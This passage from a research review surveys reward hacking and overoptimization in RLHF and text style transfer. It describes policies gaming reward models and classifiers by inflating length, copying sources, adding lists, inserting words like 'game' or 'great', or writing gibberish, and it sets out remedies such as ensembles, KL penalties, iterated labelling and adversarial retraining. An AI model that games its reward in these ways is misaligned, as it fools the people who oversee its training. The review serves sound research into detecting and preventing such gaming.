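Coste and colleagues repeated the synthetic experiment of Gao and colleagues with openly available models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble contained five proxies trained on the same 46,000 prompts. The five differed only in the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data. Coste and colleagues also ran the experiment with a quarter of the labels flipped, because people often disagree about which response is better.

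In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of the 44-million-parameter model raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single model. The abstract gives the largest gain as 70%. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization, but taking the minimum or using the variance rule did not.

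A percentage gain in reward depends on where the scale's zero is, so win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, the responses chosen by the mean, the minimum and the variance rule beat those chosen by a single model in 57.8%, 58.3% and 58.2% of cases, respectively. Most of that benefit evidently came from having five models rather than from the choice of rule. The rule mattered more in reinforcement learning. With the largest proxies, the policy trained on the mean won 56.2% of comparisons and the one trained with the variance penalty won 63.1%, though these figures vary by about three points depending on which single model is used for comparison.

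Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a coefficient 20 times as large, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. An ensemble and a KL penalty therefore work well together, since the ensemble removes some of the errors that the penalty would otherwise have to keep the policy from exploiting.

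With noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy trained on their mean, but to only about 1.2 times when it trained with a variance penalty. Training on the mean failed because the policy moved towards responses that only some of the models overrated.

In this experiment, validation loss didn't identify in advance which of the five reward models was safe to use alone. The model with the highest loss was not overoptimized, while some with lower losses were. Developers therefore can't rely on validation loss to pick one model and avoid running all five. An ensemble of five was probably large enough, because performance improved noticeably from three members to four but hardly at all from four to five.

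The experiment was a favorable test for ensembles because the wrong labels were random. Those labels shared no feature that a policy could reproduce, and models trained with different seeds could fit them differently. Human raters also make systematic mistakes, which every model trained on their choices can learn.

### Mistakes that every member makes

A short calculation shows why shared errors matter more than the number of models. Suppose each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$. The error in the mean of $k$ scores then has variance

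$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

Averaging the scores of five models reduces the variance of the error to a fifth if the models' errors are independent, but only to 0.6 of its original value if the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more models can never bring the variance below half.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether different pretraining makes reward models' errors more independent. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies at each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

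On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest reward models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs usually ranked different summaries first out of 16. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, including on high scores for summaries that the other models scored lower. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement among the reward models.

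Ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they shared one. In best-of-$n$ sampling for Reddit summaries, the summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time, according to a still larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. In reinforcement learning, overoptimization was most pronounced with single models and still common with ensembles that shared pretraining. It occurred in ensembles with separate pretraining only when their members were of the smallest size.

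The minimum did worse than the other rules overall, and the mean was usually among the best. Conservative rules did have a slight advantage with the smaller reward models on summarization. Model size may therefore help explain the apparent conflict with the results of Coste and colleagues. Their main results come from even smaller proxy models, whose scores probably vary more from seed to seed.

Some exploits survived even in ensembles with separate pretraining:

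| Task | Effect of training against the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | About half of responses became lists |
| Reddit summaries | Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the post |
| Factually consistent news summaries | Summaries became shorter and left out numbers |

The lists are the most surprising, because they made up only about 8% of the responses in the preference data and were about as common among rejected responses as among preferred ones. Reward models can therefore share an error that a simple count of the labels would not reveal. When the researchers trained a policy against each of the five members individually, three of the policies produced the same abundance of lists.

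Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models in an ensemble give usefully different scores to responses near the boundary between good and bad, but may all err in the same direction on responses far from their training data. Optimization moves the policy toward responses of the second kind, for which agreement among the scores is poor evidence that they are correct.

Changing the architecture doesn't remove errors that come from the data, as Liu and colleagues found when BERT also accepted most of the gaming model's Amazon outputs. An ensemble would probably have done little against "game" on Amazon or "great" on Yelp, since any classifier trained on those reviews can learn what the words usually indicate. It might have helped more against gradient-guided edits that push a latent code just across one classifier's decision boundary, because a separately trained classifier's boundary would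 probably be slightly different.

Training each scoring model on different data should make the models' errors more independent, but each model then has less data to learn from. Coste and colleagues therefore gave every model the full dataset. Even separate datasets may come from raters with the same habits.

Once developers know that their scoring models share a bias, they can add a separate score that opposes it, such as a length penalty. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns in its subtitle that fixing a single bias redirects the optimization pressure. Pang and colleagues suspected in 2022 that banning individual phrases would have the same effect.

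### Merging several reward models into one

An ensemble of five separate reward models takes about five times as much computation to score a response as a single one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this cost by fine-tuning several reward models and averaging their parameters:

$$\bar\phi=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\phi_i.$$

The result is one model of the original size. When networks are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, weighted averages of their parameters tend to be good models too, whereas averaging the parameters of unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model. Ramé and colleagues report that, in a summarization experiment, a policy trained with the averaged reward model had a win rate of 79.4% against one trained with a single reward model.

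The members have to share their pretraining for this to work, and Eisenstein and colleagues had found that shared pretraining limits an ensemble's diversity. Merging also discards the disagreement among the members, so a training program can no longer use the minimum or penalize the variance. If the members differed only in a final linear layer with weights $w_i$ applied to the same features $h$, the merged model would return exactly the mean of their scores:

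$$\bar w\cdot h=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\cdot h.$$

In the invented example above, that would let the exploit of one model win. *WARM* averages more of the network than this, so its scores don't have to equal the mean of the individual models' scores. The researchers report that it handles inconsistent labels better. The journalist Roger Montti quotes them acknowledging that it doesn't remove every misleading pattern or bias in the preference data.

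*UMM-RM* (2025) surveys other ways to save computation. One puts several output layers on a single shared network. Another gives each ensemble member a small set of extra parameters, called a LoRA adapter, which was more effective against reward hacking than separate output layers in an earlier comparison. *UMM-RM* itself merges a reward model made of several expert sub-networks into a simpler one. Sharing more of the network among ensemble members reduces computation but makes them more likely to make the same mistakes.

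### Evaluation measures that cover for one another

Evaluators can also miss the same errors as the scoring models they check. In style transfer, researchers first had to show that one measure wasn't enough. Pang and Gimpel tracked a 2017 system as it learned to rewrite "the host that walked us to the table and left without a word" as a positive review.

| Passes over the data | What the output said | Accuracy | Similarity |
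|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Broken-off praise for the food, with no host or table | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 3.3 | An owner went to the table and "made a smile" | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 7.5 | The host walked to the table and was "quite perfect", in faulty grammar | 0.58 | 0.81 |

Anyone who stopped training at the highest accuracy would get a system that had abandoned the source. Choosing by similarity alone would favor copying. A sentence can also do well on both measures while being ungrammatical, so Pang and Gimpel added perplexity. For accuracy $a$, similarity $s$ and perplexity $P$, their combined score is

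$$\left([100a-63]_+\,[100s-71]_+\,\min\{[97-P]_+,\,[P+37]_+\}\right)^{1/3},$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The score is zero if any of the three properties is bad enough. It is highest at a perplexity of 30, because text with an unusually low perplexity tends to be a meaningless string of common words. Among the rows in the table, only the middle one can score above zero, since the first fails on similarity and the last on accuracy.

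The researchers fitted the thresholds to human choices between 300 pairs of rewrites, and report that the score agreed with people on 258 of 300 pairs. These may be the same pairs, in which case the agreement is somewhat inflated. The individual measures also did well, with rank correlations of 0.79 for similarity and 0.81 for perplexity on Yelp. Mukherjee and colleagues found much weaker correlations in 2025, but for different systems, including large language models. Crude measures may work better when some outputs are obviously broken.

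Three good measures can still give a misleading result if researchers average each one over the whole test set before combining them. Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, examined 23 style transfer papers and found that only five combined their measures into one number, and some of those five averaged first. Suppose a system copies one sentence, which keeps the content but has the wrong style, and replaces another with an unrelated sentence in the right style. Its average accuracy and similarity are both 0.5, and its fluency is 1, so the geometric mean is 0.63, although neither output is a successful rewrite.

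Krishna and colleagues built such a system for formality transfer. It copied the source 40% of the time and otherwise returned a random sentence in the target style. They compared it with two published systems and with their own method, using both the usual combination and one that multiplies the three scores for each sentence before averaging:

$$J=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{accuracy}_i\times\text{similarity}_i\times\text{fluency}_i.$$

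Accuracy and fluency are each 0 or 1 for a sentence, so an output that fails on either gets an overall score of 0. The table gives all scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | Accuracy | Similarity | Fluency | Averaged first | Multiplied first ($J$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or random sentence | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| Published system, 2019 | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
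| Published system, 2020 | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 18.6 |
| Krishna and colleagues | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 45.5 |

Averaging each measure before multiplying let the fake system narrowly beat both published ones. Multiplying the measures for each output before averaging exposed it, because a high score on one measure could no longer make up for a low score on another. Taking the minimum score across several reward models exposes an exploit of one model for much the same reason.

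Multiplying the scores doesn't help when a single output does well on all of them. A Yelp review with "great" added to the front has a high style score and is still very similar to the original, so only the fluency measure could reject it. Krishna and colleagues replaced perplexity with a classifier trained on grammaticality judgments, which might have rejected such a review where perplexity did not.

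Their own system has no style classifier in its training objective, so the generator has no classifier score to exploit. They paraphrase sentences to remove the style, then train a model to restore the original sentence from the paraphrase. The evaluation wasn't completely independent of training, because the similarity model that measured the outputs had also helped select the paraphraser's training data. Human raters, who judged meaning and grammar, also strongly preferred the system.

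### Held-out reward models and human raters

The equivalent check in RLHF is a held-out reward model, which scores the policy's responses but is not used to train it. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate parts of their preference data, then used one to train the policy and the other to evaluate it. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Because both reward models were pretrained on the same data, the gap may understate the extent of reward hacking.

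Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with two evaluators. One was a larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preferences as the models in the ensemble. The other was PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those preferences and was prompted to choose the better response. Ensembles did better than single reward models under both evaluators. But PaLM 2's judgments revealed more reward hacking, with win rates that fell as the policy's KL divergence grew. Evidently, even a larger evaluator can miss reward hacking if it was trained on the same preferences.

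General language models also have biases, and several models may share the same ones. Mahmoud and colleagues required a unanimous verdict from a panel of models, which reduces false alarms but misses any exploit that fools even one of them.

Human raters don't share a reward model's pretraining, so they can catch errors that come from how models generalize. They can't catch biases they share with the people who labelled the preference data, and they find some qualities hard to judge. Krishna and colleagues asked crowd workers about meaning and grammar but not about style, because untrained workers would have struggled to recognize the target styles. As a result, their study had no human check on style, the quality most exposed to classifier gaming.

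Any measure becomes less independent when developers use it to make choices about a system. Pang and Gimpel proposed their measures partly for deciding when to stop training and which version to keep. Choosing among a few dozen versions optimizes against a measure much less strongly than reinforcement learning does, but it still favors versions that score higher than they deserve. A final evaluation should therefore use at least one measure that had no part in selecting the system.

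## Retraining the scoring model during training

The members of an ensemble tend to make the same mistakes about text that their training data doesn't cover. Retraining addresses this by adding the writing model's own outputs to that data. These outputs then need labels. In 2019, one style transfer system labelled them automatically, while an RLHF experiment paid people to do it.

### The adversarial loop in style transfer

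*Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* scores style with a recurrent network first trained to tell the two styles apart. The researchers found that training this network once was not enough, because the generator learned to maximize the style reward without producing sentences in the target style.

They therefore kept training the network, now called a discriminator, alongside the generator. At each update, the program takes $K$ sentences that people wrote in the target style and $K$ that the generator wrote. If $D_\phi(y)$ is the discriminator's score for sentence $y$, between 0 and 1, the loss is

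$$L_D(\phi)=-\frac{1}{K}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\left(1-D_\phi(y_k^{\text{model}})\right)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log D_\phi(y_k^{\text{human}})\right].$$

A generated sentence that scores 0.9 adds 2.3 to the sum, while one that scores 0.1 adds only 0.1. The discriminator therefore learns to give generated sentences low scores, and the generator trains against the new scores. If the generator overuses a trick, the discriminator soon learns to treat it as a sign of generated text, and the trick no longer earns high scores.

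A separate classifier assigned 98% of the finished system's positive rewrites of Yelp reviews to the target style, and 99% of its negative ones. Human judges comparing each rewrite with its source picked the rewrite as closer to the target style in 90% and 91% of cases, respectively. The main results don't include a system with a fixed discriminator, so they don't measure how much the loop helped. The loop didn't guarantee good sentences. The system rewrote one complaint about bad fries and burgers as "Love you fries, burgers, always fun burger, authentic!"

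### Repairing the Yelp and Amazon systems

Liu and colleagues used two versions of this remedy in 2020. On Yelp, where the generator had put "great" in front of sentences, they added an adversarial discriminator as a separate network that ignores style. When they then deleted the first word of every output, accuracy fell 6 points, from 94.2% to 88.2%. Without the discriminator, it had fallen 37 points.

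The discriminator may not account for all of the improvement, because the unrepaired system also lacked the fluency reward. The version with BLEU as the content reward still put "great" in front of some sentences, even though it apparently had the discriminator too. Human judgment was also part of the repair, because Liu and colleagues read outputs when choosing the reward weights.

On Amazon, the discriminator was apparently already in place when the generator learned to write "game" and "phone". Its weight in the reward was only 0.5, against 2 for the style classifier. The repair there was to keep training the style classifier. Let $f(y,s)$ be its estimate of the probability that sentence $y$ fits style $s$. For a real sentence $x$ of style $s$, and the generator's rewrite $\hat y$ in the other style $s'$, the classifier's training maximizes

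$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log f(x,s)+\log\left(1-f(x,s')\right)+\log\left(1-f(\hat y,s')\right)\right].$$

The middle term, which has no counterpart in the 2019 loss, uses real sentences paired with the wrong style label. The classifier therefore keeps learning to tell the styles apart as well as to tell real text from generated text.

The table counts the two words in 500 sentences for each direction of transfer.

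| Word | Source reviews | In the source | Human rewrites | Fixed classifier | Updated classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Game" | Positive | 0 | 1 | 291 | 26 |
| "Game" | Negative | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| "Phone" | Positive | 20 | 18 | 190 | 19 |
| "Phone" | Negative | 6 | 6 | 4 | 45 |

Updating the classifier removed more than 90% of the added "games", but the generator still used the word 26 times where people used it once. In the other direction, people kept all ten "games" from the source, while the generator trained with the updated classifier kept none. The counts of 190 and 4 for "phone" may be in the wrong columns, because the word is more typical of positive reviews and a generator should add it when rewriting negative ones, as it did in the complaint about jeans.

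### Why "game" didn't disappear

The new training objective can explain why some "games" remained. Suppose a word appears in a share $a$ of real sentences in the target style, $b$ of real sentences in the other style, and $g$ of generated ones. A classifier that judged by this word alone would maximize $a\log f+(b+g)\log(1-f)$, which gives

$$f=\frac{a}{a+b+g}.$$

A word that is equally common in all three groups scores 1/3, so the generator gains nothing by adding it. "Game" appears in about 2.7% of negative Amazon reviews and 0.02% of positive ones (counting it at most once per sentence). Without generated sentences in the training data, the word scores 0.99 as a sign of a negative review. Including the gaming generator's outputs lowers that score to 0.04, so adding the word now works against the generator.

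The score returns to 1/3 when $g=2a-b$, which is 5.4%, or 27 sentences in 500. The repaired generator used "game" 26 times. The close agreement is partly luck, because the same calculation gives 27 for "phone" in rewrites of negative reviews, where the generator used it 45 times. Still, the calculation shows why more updates of this kind wouldn't bring the count down to 1. They discourage the generator from using "game" far more often than negative reviews do, but they can't train it to leave games out of a review of a beef dish, because the classifier isn't given the source.

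### Good rewrites labelled as bad

Automatic labels cost nothing, but they treat every generated sentence as a failure. If people write a sentence with probability $h(y)$ in the target style and the generator writes it with probability $g(y)$, the discriminator that minimizes the 2019 loss is

$$D^*(y)=\frac{h(y)}{h(y)+g(y)}.$$

Style doesn't appear in this formula. A good positive review scores 0.2 if the generator writes it four times as often as people do. A generator that exactly matched the human collection would get 0.5 for everything it wrote, so the style score would no longer provide any information for training it.

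The labels do less harm early in training. A generator that mostly copies negative reviews produces text that lacks the positive style, so the failure label is correct and the discriminator learns about sentiment. As the generator improves, more of the labels become wrong. Human judges found that nine in ten of the finished Yelp rewrites had moved towards the target style, but another discriminator update would label all of them as failures. By then, the rewrites differ from real reviews mostly in signs of machine writing, such as odd grammar or repeated phrases.

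The classifier that Liu and colleagues updated on Amazon is less prone to this problem because it is also trained on real sentences from the other style. Even if the generator's output matched the target collection exactly, a word found only in the target style would score 1/2, a neutral word 1/3, and a word found only in the other style 0.

Retraining works better when the automatic labels are correct. In *Effective writing style transfer via combinatorial paraphrasing*, Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) studied people who disguise their writing style to stay anonymous. An opponent tries to identify them with an authorship classifier, and can retrain it on disguised text. Disguising a text doesn't change who wrote it, so these labels are always correct.

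In a test with two authors, a program chose paraphrases of their sentences to fool the classifier. The classifier then recognized only 36% of one author's disguised sentences and 52% of the other's. After retraining, it recognized 88% and 92%. But when the program chose paraphrases at random, retraining lowered recognition from 74% to 47% for one author and from 89% to 38% for the other.

Gröndahl and Asokan suggest that the variety of random paraphrases made each author's habits less prominent in the new training data. Changes aimed at fooling a particular classifier presumably follow a more regular pattern, which a retrained classifier can learn. A generator trained against a style classifier should leave such a pattern too. However, there is no automatic way to know whether the generator's rewrites have the target style, so the program can't label them reliably.

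### Paying people to label new outputs

Ziegler and colleagues compared two ways of collecting human preferences. In offline collection, people judge only the original model's outputs, and the reward model then stays fixed. In online collection, people also judge outputs from the policy as it trains, and the reward model learns from those judgments.

Their online system trained the reward model once before reinforcement learning and 19 more times during it. Each time, it started again from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. The number of labels required before training episode $n$ was

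$$l(n)=N_0+(N-N_0)\left[1-\left(1-\frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right],$$

where $N_0$ is the initial number of labels, $N$ the final number and $N_\pi$ the total number of episodes, two million. Halfway through training, the system had collected three quarters of the additional labels. If the labels fell behind schedule, training paused until people caught up.

The table shows how often raters preferred the policy with online labels to one with the same number of offline labels.

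| Task | Labels | Online policy preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

(The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, which doesn't match its table of results.) The offline policy's summaries were also often inaccurate. Online labels therefore seem to have mattered for summarization but not for style, though the researchers warn that training runs varied considerably and say they lacked the resources to repeat many of them.

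They suggest that the style tasks need very little data. Earlier work showed that a language model can learn to recognize sentiment from a handful of labelled examples, so a few thousand judgments of the original model's text may be enough to train the reward model.

Another possible explanation is that the policy's behavior changed more. The original model began its summaries with the first three words of the source for 1.3% of Reddit posts and 10.4% of news articles. The policy trained with online labels did so for 28.3% and 77.6%. A reward model trained only on the original summaries would have had relatively few copied openings in its training data, but would have had to score a policy that produced them often. The style policies could change less because a controller limited their KL divergence.

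Fresh labels didn't stop the copying, because raters liked copied sentences and each new batch of labels trained the reward model to score them highly. Collecting labels during training also made the raters' work harder to check. The company that supplied the raters tested them using hidden comparisons with known answers, but these used the original model's outputs. As the policy changed, raters could tell the test items from the real ones. By the time the company identified a poor rater, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model.

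Ziegler and colleagues concluded that researchers should collect labels in batches. People judge a batch of outputs, and the reward model trains on their judgments. The reward model then stays fixed while the policy trains, after which people judge a batch from the new policy. This leaves time to check the labels and makes the software much simpler.

### Iterated RLHF

Researchers now call this procedure iterated RLHF. The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains why it is used: the original model writes mostly mediocre responses, so a reward model trained on them becomes unreliable for the better responses a trained policy writes. The review describes repeated labelling as effective but expensive and slow.

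In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether retraining the reward model prevents overoptimization or only delays it. They ran four rounds of training with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. In place of human raters, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled responses to 1,000 prompts in each round. They repeated most versions of the experiment eight times with different random seeds.

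The experiment varied what the system carries from one round to the next.

| What is carried over | Options | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Everything |
| Reward models | Newest only, a mean or minimum over all rounds, or averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models |
| Starting policy | The original, the previous round's, or a blend | The original |

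In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, falling below zero. By the fourth round, the gold reward no longer collapsed in the systems that restarted from the original policy, however they combined their data. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. A little overoptimization remained after the fourth, and the proxy's scores still diverged from the gold scores as the policy moved further from its starting point.

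The experiment also helps separate the effect of newer data from the effect of more data. A system that pools four rounds has four times as many comparisons as it had in round one, so it should do better from the extra data alone. But a system that keeps only the newest round always has the same number of comparisons, and it also avoided the collapse. Its advantage must come largely from comparing responses from a policy that has already been trained. A fixed-size sample from all rounds did slightly better than the newest round alone, which suggests that old comparisons remain useful. They may keep the reward model from repeating mistakes it has already corrected.

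Gaming can return if the policy isn't reset between rounds, because a better reward model doesn't quickly undo habits the policy learned from a worse one. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in round two, and their average gold reward didn't rise above zero in rounds three and four. Long training had also reduced the variety of their outputs, leaving them fewer alternatives to learn from.

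The blended starting policy averages parameters:

$$\theta_k^{\text{init}}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{init}}+\eta\,\theta_{k-1},$$

where $\theta_{k-1}^{\text{init}}$ and $\theta_{k-1}$ are the previous round's parameters before and after training, and $\eta$ sets how much of the training to keep. On average, blended policies improved from round to round, but the most badly overoptimized ones didn't recover. Restarting from the original policy was more reliable, at the price of discarding all earlier policy training.

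These results probably overstate how well iterated RLHF works. The simulated rater was perfectly consistent and cost almost nothing, whereas human raters disagree, get tired and have biases such as the preference for copied text. The models were also very small by 2025 standards.

### Searching for a reward model's mistakes

An adversarial search can find a reward model's mistakes before the policy being trained against it does. Bukharin and colleagues had an attacking policy generate responses on which two reward models disagreed, then used those responses to repair the model under attack, without human labels.

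Filtering reduces the risk of wrong labels. A response enters the training data only if the target reward model scores it above the original policy's average for that prompt and the two reward models disagree by at least 1.96 standard deviations more than usual. The program labels this response as rejected and pairs it with an ordinary response of above-average reward, labeled as preferred. It adds about 1,000 such pairs to the human preference data and trains a new reward model from scratch.

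A test with a synthetic gold reward supports using only extreme cases. The correlation between reward model disagreement and quality was −0.70 among adversarial responses but only −0.05 among ordinary ones. In the same setting, 93% of the filtered responses met a strict standard for true exploits, compared with 73% without the filter. The standard required a score above average on the target reward model and in about the bottom 5% on the gold reward.

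After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks. With real preference data, policies trained against the repaired reward model stayed better than the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary one. In the synthetic test, however, peak policy quality rose only slightly. The repair mainly made it safer to keep training. Accuracy on a standard reward model benchmark rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

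The method took 672 hours on A100 processors, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Training the adversarial policy takes as long as training the real one, so each round adds about as much computing time as a complete RLHF run.

Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the adversarial responses are too similar, so a reward model trained on too many of them overfits. The search also misses any response that both reward models overrate, so although it stopped finding exploits after two rounds, a policy might still find others.

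An easier way to label examples automatically is to take a good response to one prompt and mark it as rejected for another, as *RRM* did in 2024. These labels are nearly always right, but the examples don't target the reward model's weaknesses. In the comparison by Bukharin and colleagues, this method did well, though training was less stable than with adversarial examples. The two methods can be combined.

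### New data without the contest

One of the two parts of the style-transfer remedy, updating the training data as the writing model changes, also works well for reward models. It helped with human labels in 2019 and with simulated labels in 2025, and it trains the reward model on the kinds of text the policy has started to write. It works best when the reward model keeps the old data and the policy restarts from the original.

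Adversarial training doesn't carry over to RLHF in its original form. It trains the generator to produce text that is indistinguishable from a human collection, which makes sense when that collection defines the target style. In RLHF, the policy is supposed to improve on the available examples. Raters preferred the 2020 summarizer's summaries to human ones more often than not, and a discriminator trained to reject every machine-written summary would have penalized the improvements along with the faults.

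The version by Bukharin and colleagues avoids this by using a separate policy as the adversary, only to produce bad examples, so the policy that people will use never has its ordinary responses marked as failures. The game becomes a way of choosing training data. Its remaining weakness is that it relies on another reward model to identify bad responses.

People could make that decision instead. Bukharin and colleagues mention a 2016 proposal to search for cases where a reward model and human raters disagree, but consider it expensive and hard to put into practice. That is probably true if raters guide the whole search. Having them check only the 1,000 or so pairs that survive the filter would take much less work than collecting the 60,000 labels used for summarization in 2019, and it would catch good responses that the program had wrongly marked as rejected.

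## Which lessons were inherited and which were found again

Researchers in style transfer and RLHF ran into several of the same failures within a few years of each other. Dates, reference lists and author names partly show how this happened. When the same lesson appears in two papers, the later one inherited it if it cites or credits the earlier one or shares an author with it. Without such a link, the later researchers found the lesson again. If both papers drew on a common source, the findings are parallel.

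This test is better at confirming that an idea was inherited than at ruling it out. Liu and colleagues trained their adversarial discriminator in what they call a min-max game with the generator. That is the central idea of generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, but Liu and colleagues don't include the 2014 paper among their 43 references. They almost certainly didn't invent the method independently, because they cite earlier style transfer systems that used it, and by 2020 most researchers in the field must have known it.

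A paper can also cite earlier work for reasons unrelated to the lesson. Stiennon and colleagues cite *Polite Dialogue Generation without Parallel Data* (2018), which is close to style transfer, but only in a list of other kinds of human feedback that might be worth trying. Shared authorship is similarly ambiguous because it shows that someone knew the earlier work, but not that they had it in mind during the later work.

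Independent discovery is also common. Pang and Gimpel note that another group proposed the same three kinds of measure for style transfer at about the same time. Ziegler and colleagues describe a separate 2019 project as concurrent work; it learned a reward for summaries from human ratings.

### The reference lists of the early RLHF papers

Two of the four tasks in Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 experiments were stylistic, and they describe the aim as continuing text "in a way that matches a target style". In their introduction, they credit earlier reinforcement learning research on translation, summarization, dialogue, storytelling and music. None of their 48 references is a style transfer paper, although Hu and colleagues had trained a text generator against attribute classifiers two and a half years earlier.

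The difference in tasks is a reasonable explanation for part of this. The 2019 policies continued a passage instead of rewriting it, so a cycle loss or any other content anchor would have had nothing to preserve. But what style transfer researchers had learned about the classifiers themselves would still have applied.

Ziegler and colleagues instead took their warning from research on summarization. They quote *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017), which concluded that optimizing a single measure such as ROUGE "can be detrimental to the model quality". They took the KL penalty from Jaques and colleagues' work on music and dialogue.

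Stiennon and colleagues list 73 references, of which the paper on polite dialogue is the closest to style transfer. They report that too much optimization made summaries worse, and compare this with the 2017 result on ROUGE and a 2019 robotics project in which learned reward functions behaved similarly.

By contrast, they inherited lessons from the 2019 paper, which six of the nine authors had worked on. They quote its admission that the raters' idea of quality differed from the researchers', and they name two changes they made in response. They collected comparisons in large batches, as the 2019 paper had recommended, and they trained the raters closely, with a shared chat room and regular feedback.

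The agreement rates suggest that this worked. In 2019, two researchers choosing the best of four Reddit summaries agreed 61% of the time, but a researcher and a hired rater agreed only 38% of the time. (The main text gives the second figure as 46%, which the appendix lists as the agreement between raters.) In 2020, with two summaries to choose from, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time and with raters 77% of the time. Agreement is more likely with two options than with four, so the percentages aren't comparable across the years, but by 2020 researchers agreed with raters at least as often as with one another.

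Later research on overoptimization built on this work. Gao and colleagues took their gold reward model from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's experiment with openly available models.

### Three warnings from 2018

Pang and Gimpel had published three warnings about style transfer a year before the first of these RLHF papers. They wrote that relying on classifier accuracy alone produces "models that completely distort the semantic content of the input sentence". RLHF researchers made the same general point about relying on scores, but credited it to work on summarization.

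The second warning was about copying. On Yelp, Pang and Gimpel found that unchanged source sentences had a BLEU score of 31.4 against human rewrites, while the best system in their comparison reached 22.5. They concluded that the field had not yet beaten the trivial method of returning the input. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues found that human raters could also prefer copying. They discussed this in terms of earlier summarization research, where copying the first three sentences was already a standard baseline.

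Pang and Gimpel also complained that researchers in their field rarely discussed when to stop training. Their own systems usually finished training with poor accuracy, and earlier versions did much better on the three measures combined. This resembles the rise and fall that Stiennon and colleagues measured in 2020, but the cause was probably different. As the style transfer systems trained, their outputs became more faithful to the source but changed its style less often, which is a trade-off between two goals. The summarizers exploited errors in a reward model.

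Neither RLHF paper cites the 2018 paper, so by the citation test these lessons were found again. The phrase "found again" may exaggerate how much the later researchers missed, since the findings on copying and stopping were only similar.

Pang and Gimpel's combined score covers different qualities, so despite the apparent match, Coste and colleagues could not have learned from it whether five models that measure the same quality make the same mistakes.

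### The same exploit, thirteen months apart

In the closest repetition, the finding appeared first in language model training and then in style transfer. In September 2019, Ziegler and colleagues reported that GPT-2 wrote gibberish to satisfy a sentiment classifier for Amazon reviews. In October 2020, Liu and colleagues reported that GPT-2 had learned the "game" and "phone" trick from a different classifier of Amazon reviews.

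Liu and colleagues cite the GPT-2 paper, whose co-author Radford also worked on the 2019 experiments, but they cite nothing on RLHF, reward hacking or Goodhart's law. By the test, they rediscovered what OpenAI researchers had already published.

Liu and colleagues also don't cite an earlier warning from their own field. *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* reported in March 2019 that a generator learned to maximize a fixed style reward without producing the style. At least three groups described the failure within 20 months, and their reference lists show no link between them. The division between the two fields can't fully explain this, because two of the groups worked on style transfer.

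Differences in vocabulary probably contributed. Liu and colleagues call their gaming outputs "adversarial examples" and describe models that trick the automatic metrics, so anyone searching for "reward hacking" would have missed their paper. Wong used that term in 2017, but in a paper about getting spam past a filter, which a style transfer researcher would have had little reason to read.

The two fields shared one relevant source, the 2017 summarization paper. Liu and colleagues cite it as a precedent for training on evaluation measures, while Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues cite it for its warning. Only the RLHF researchers appear to have taken the lesson from it. The style transfer researchers took the method and then discovered the problem in their own outputs. A strict reading of the test would make the findings parallel, but that would be misleading given this difference.

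### Two researchers who had worked on style transfer

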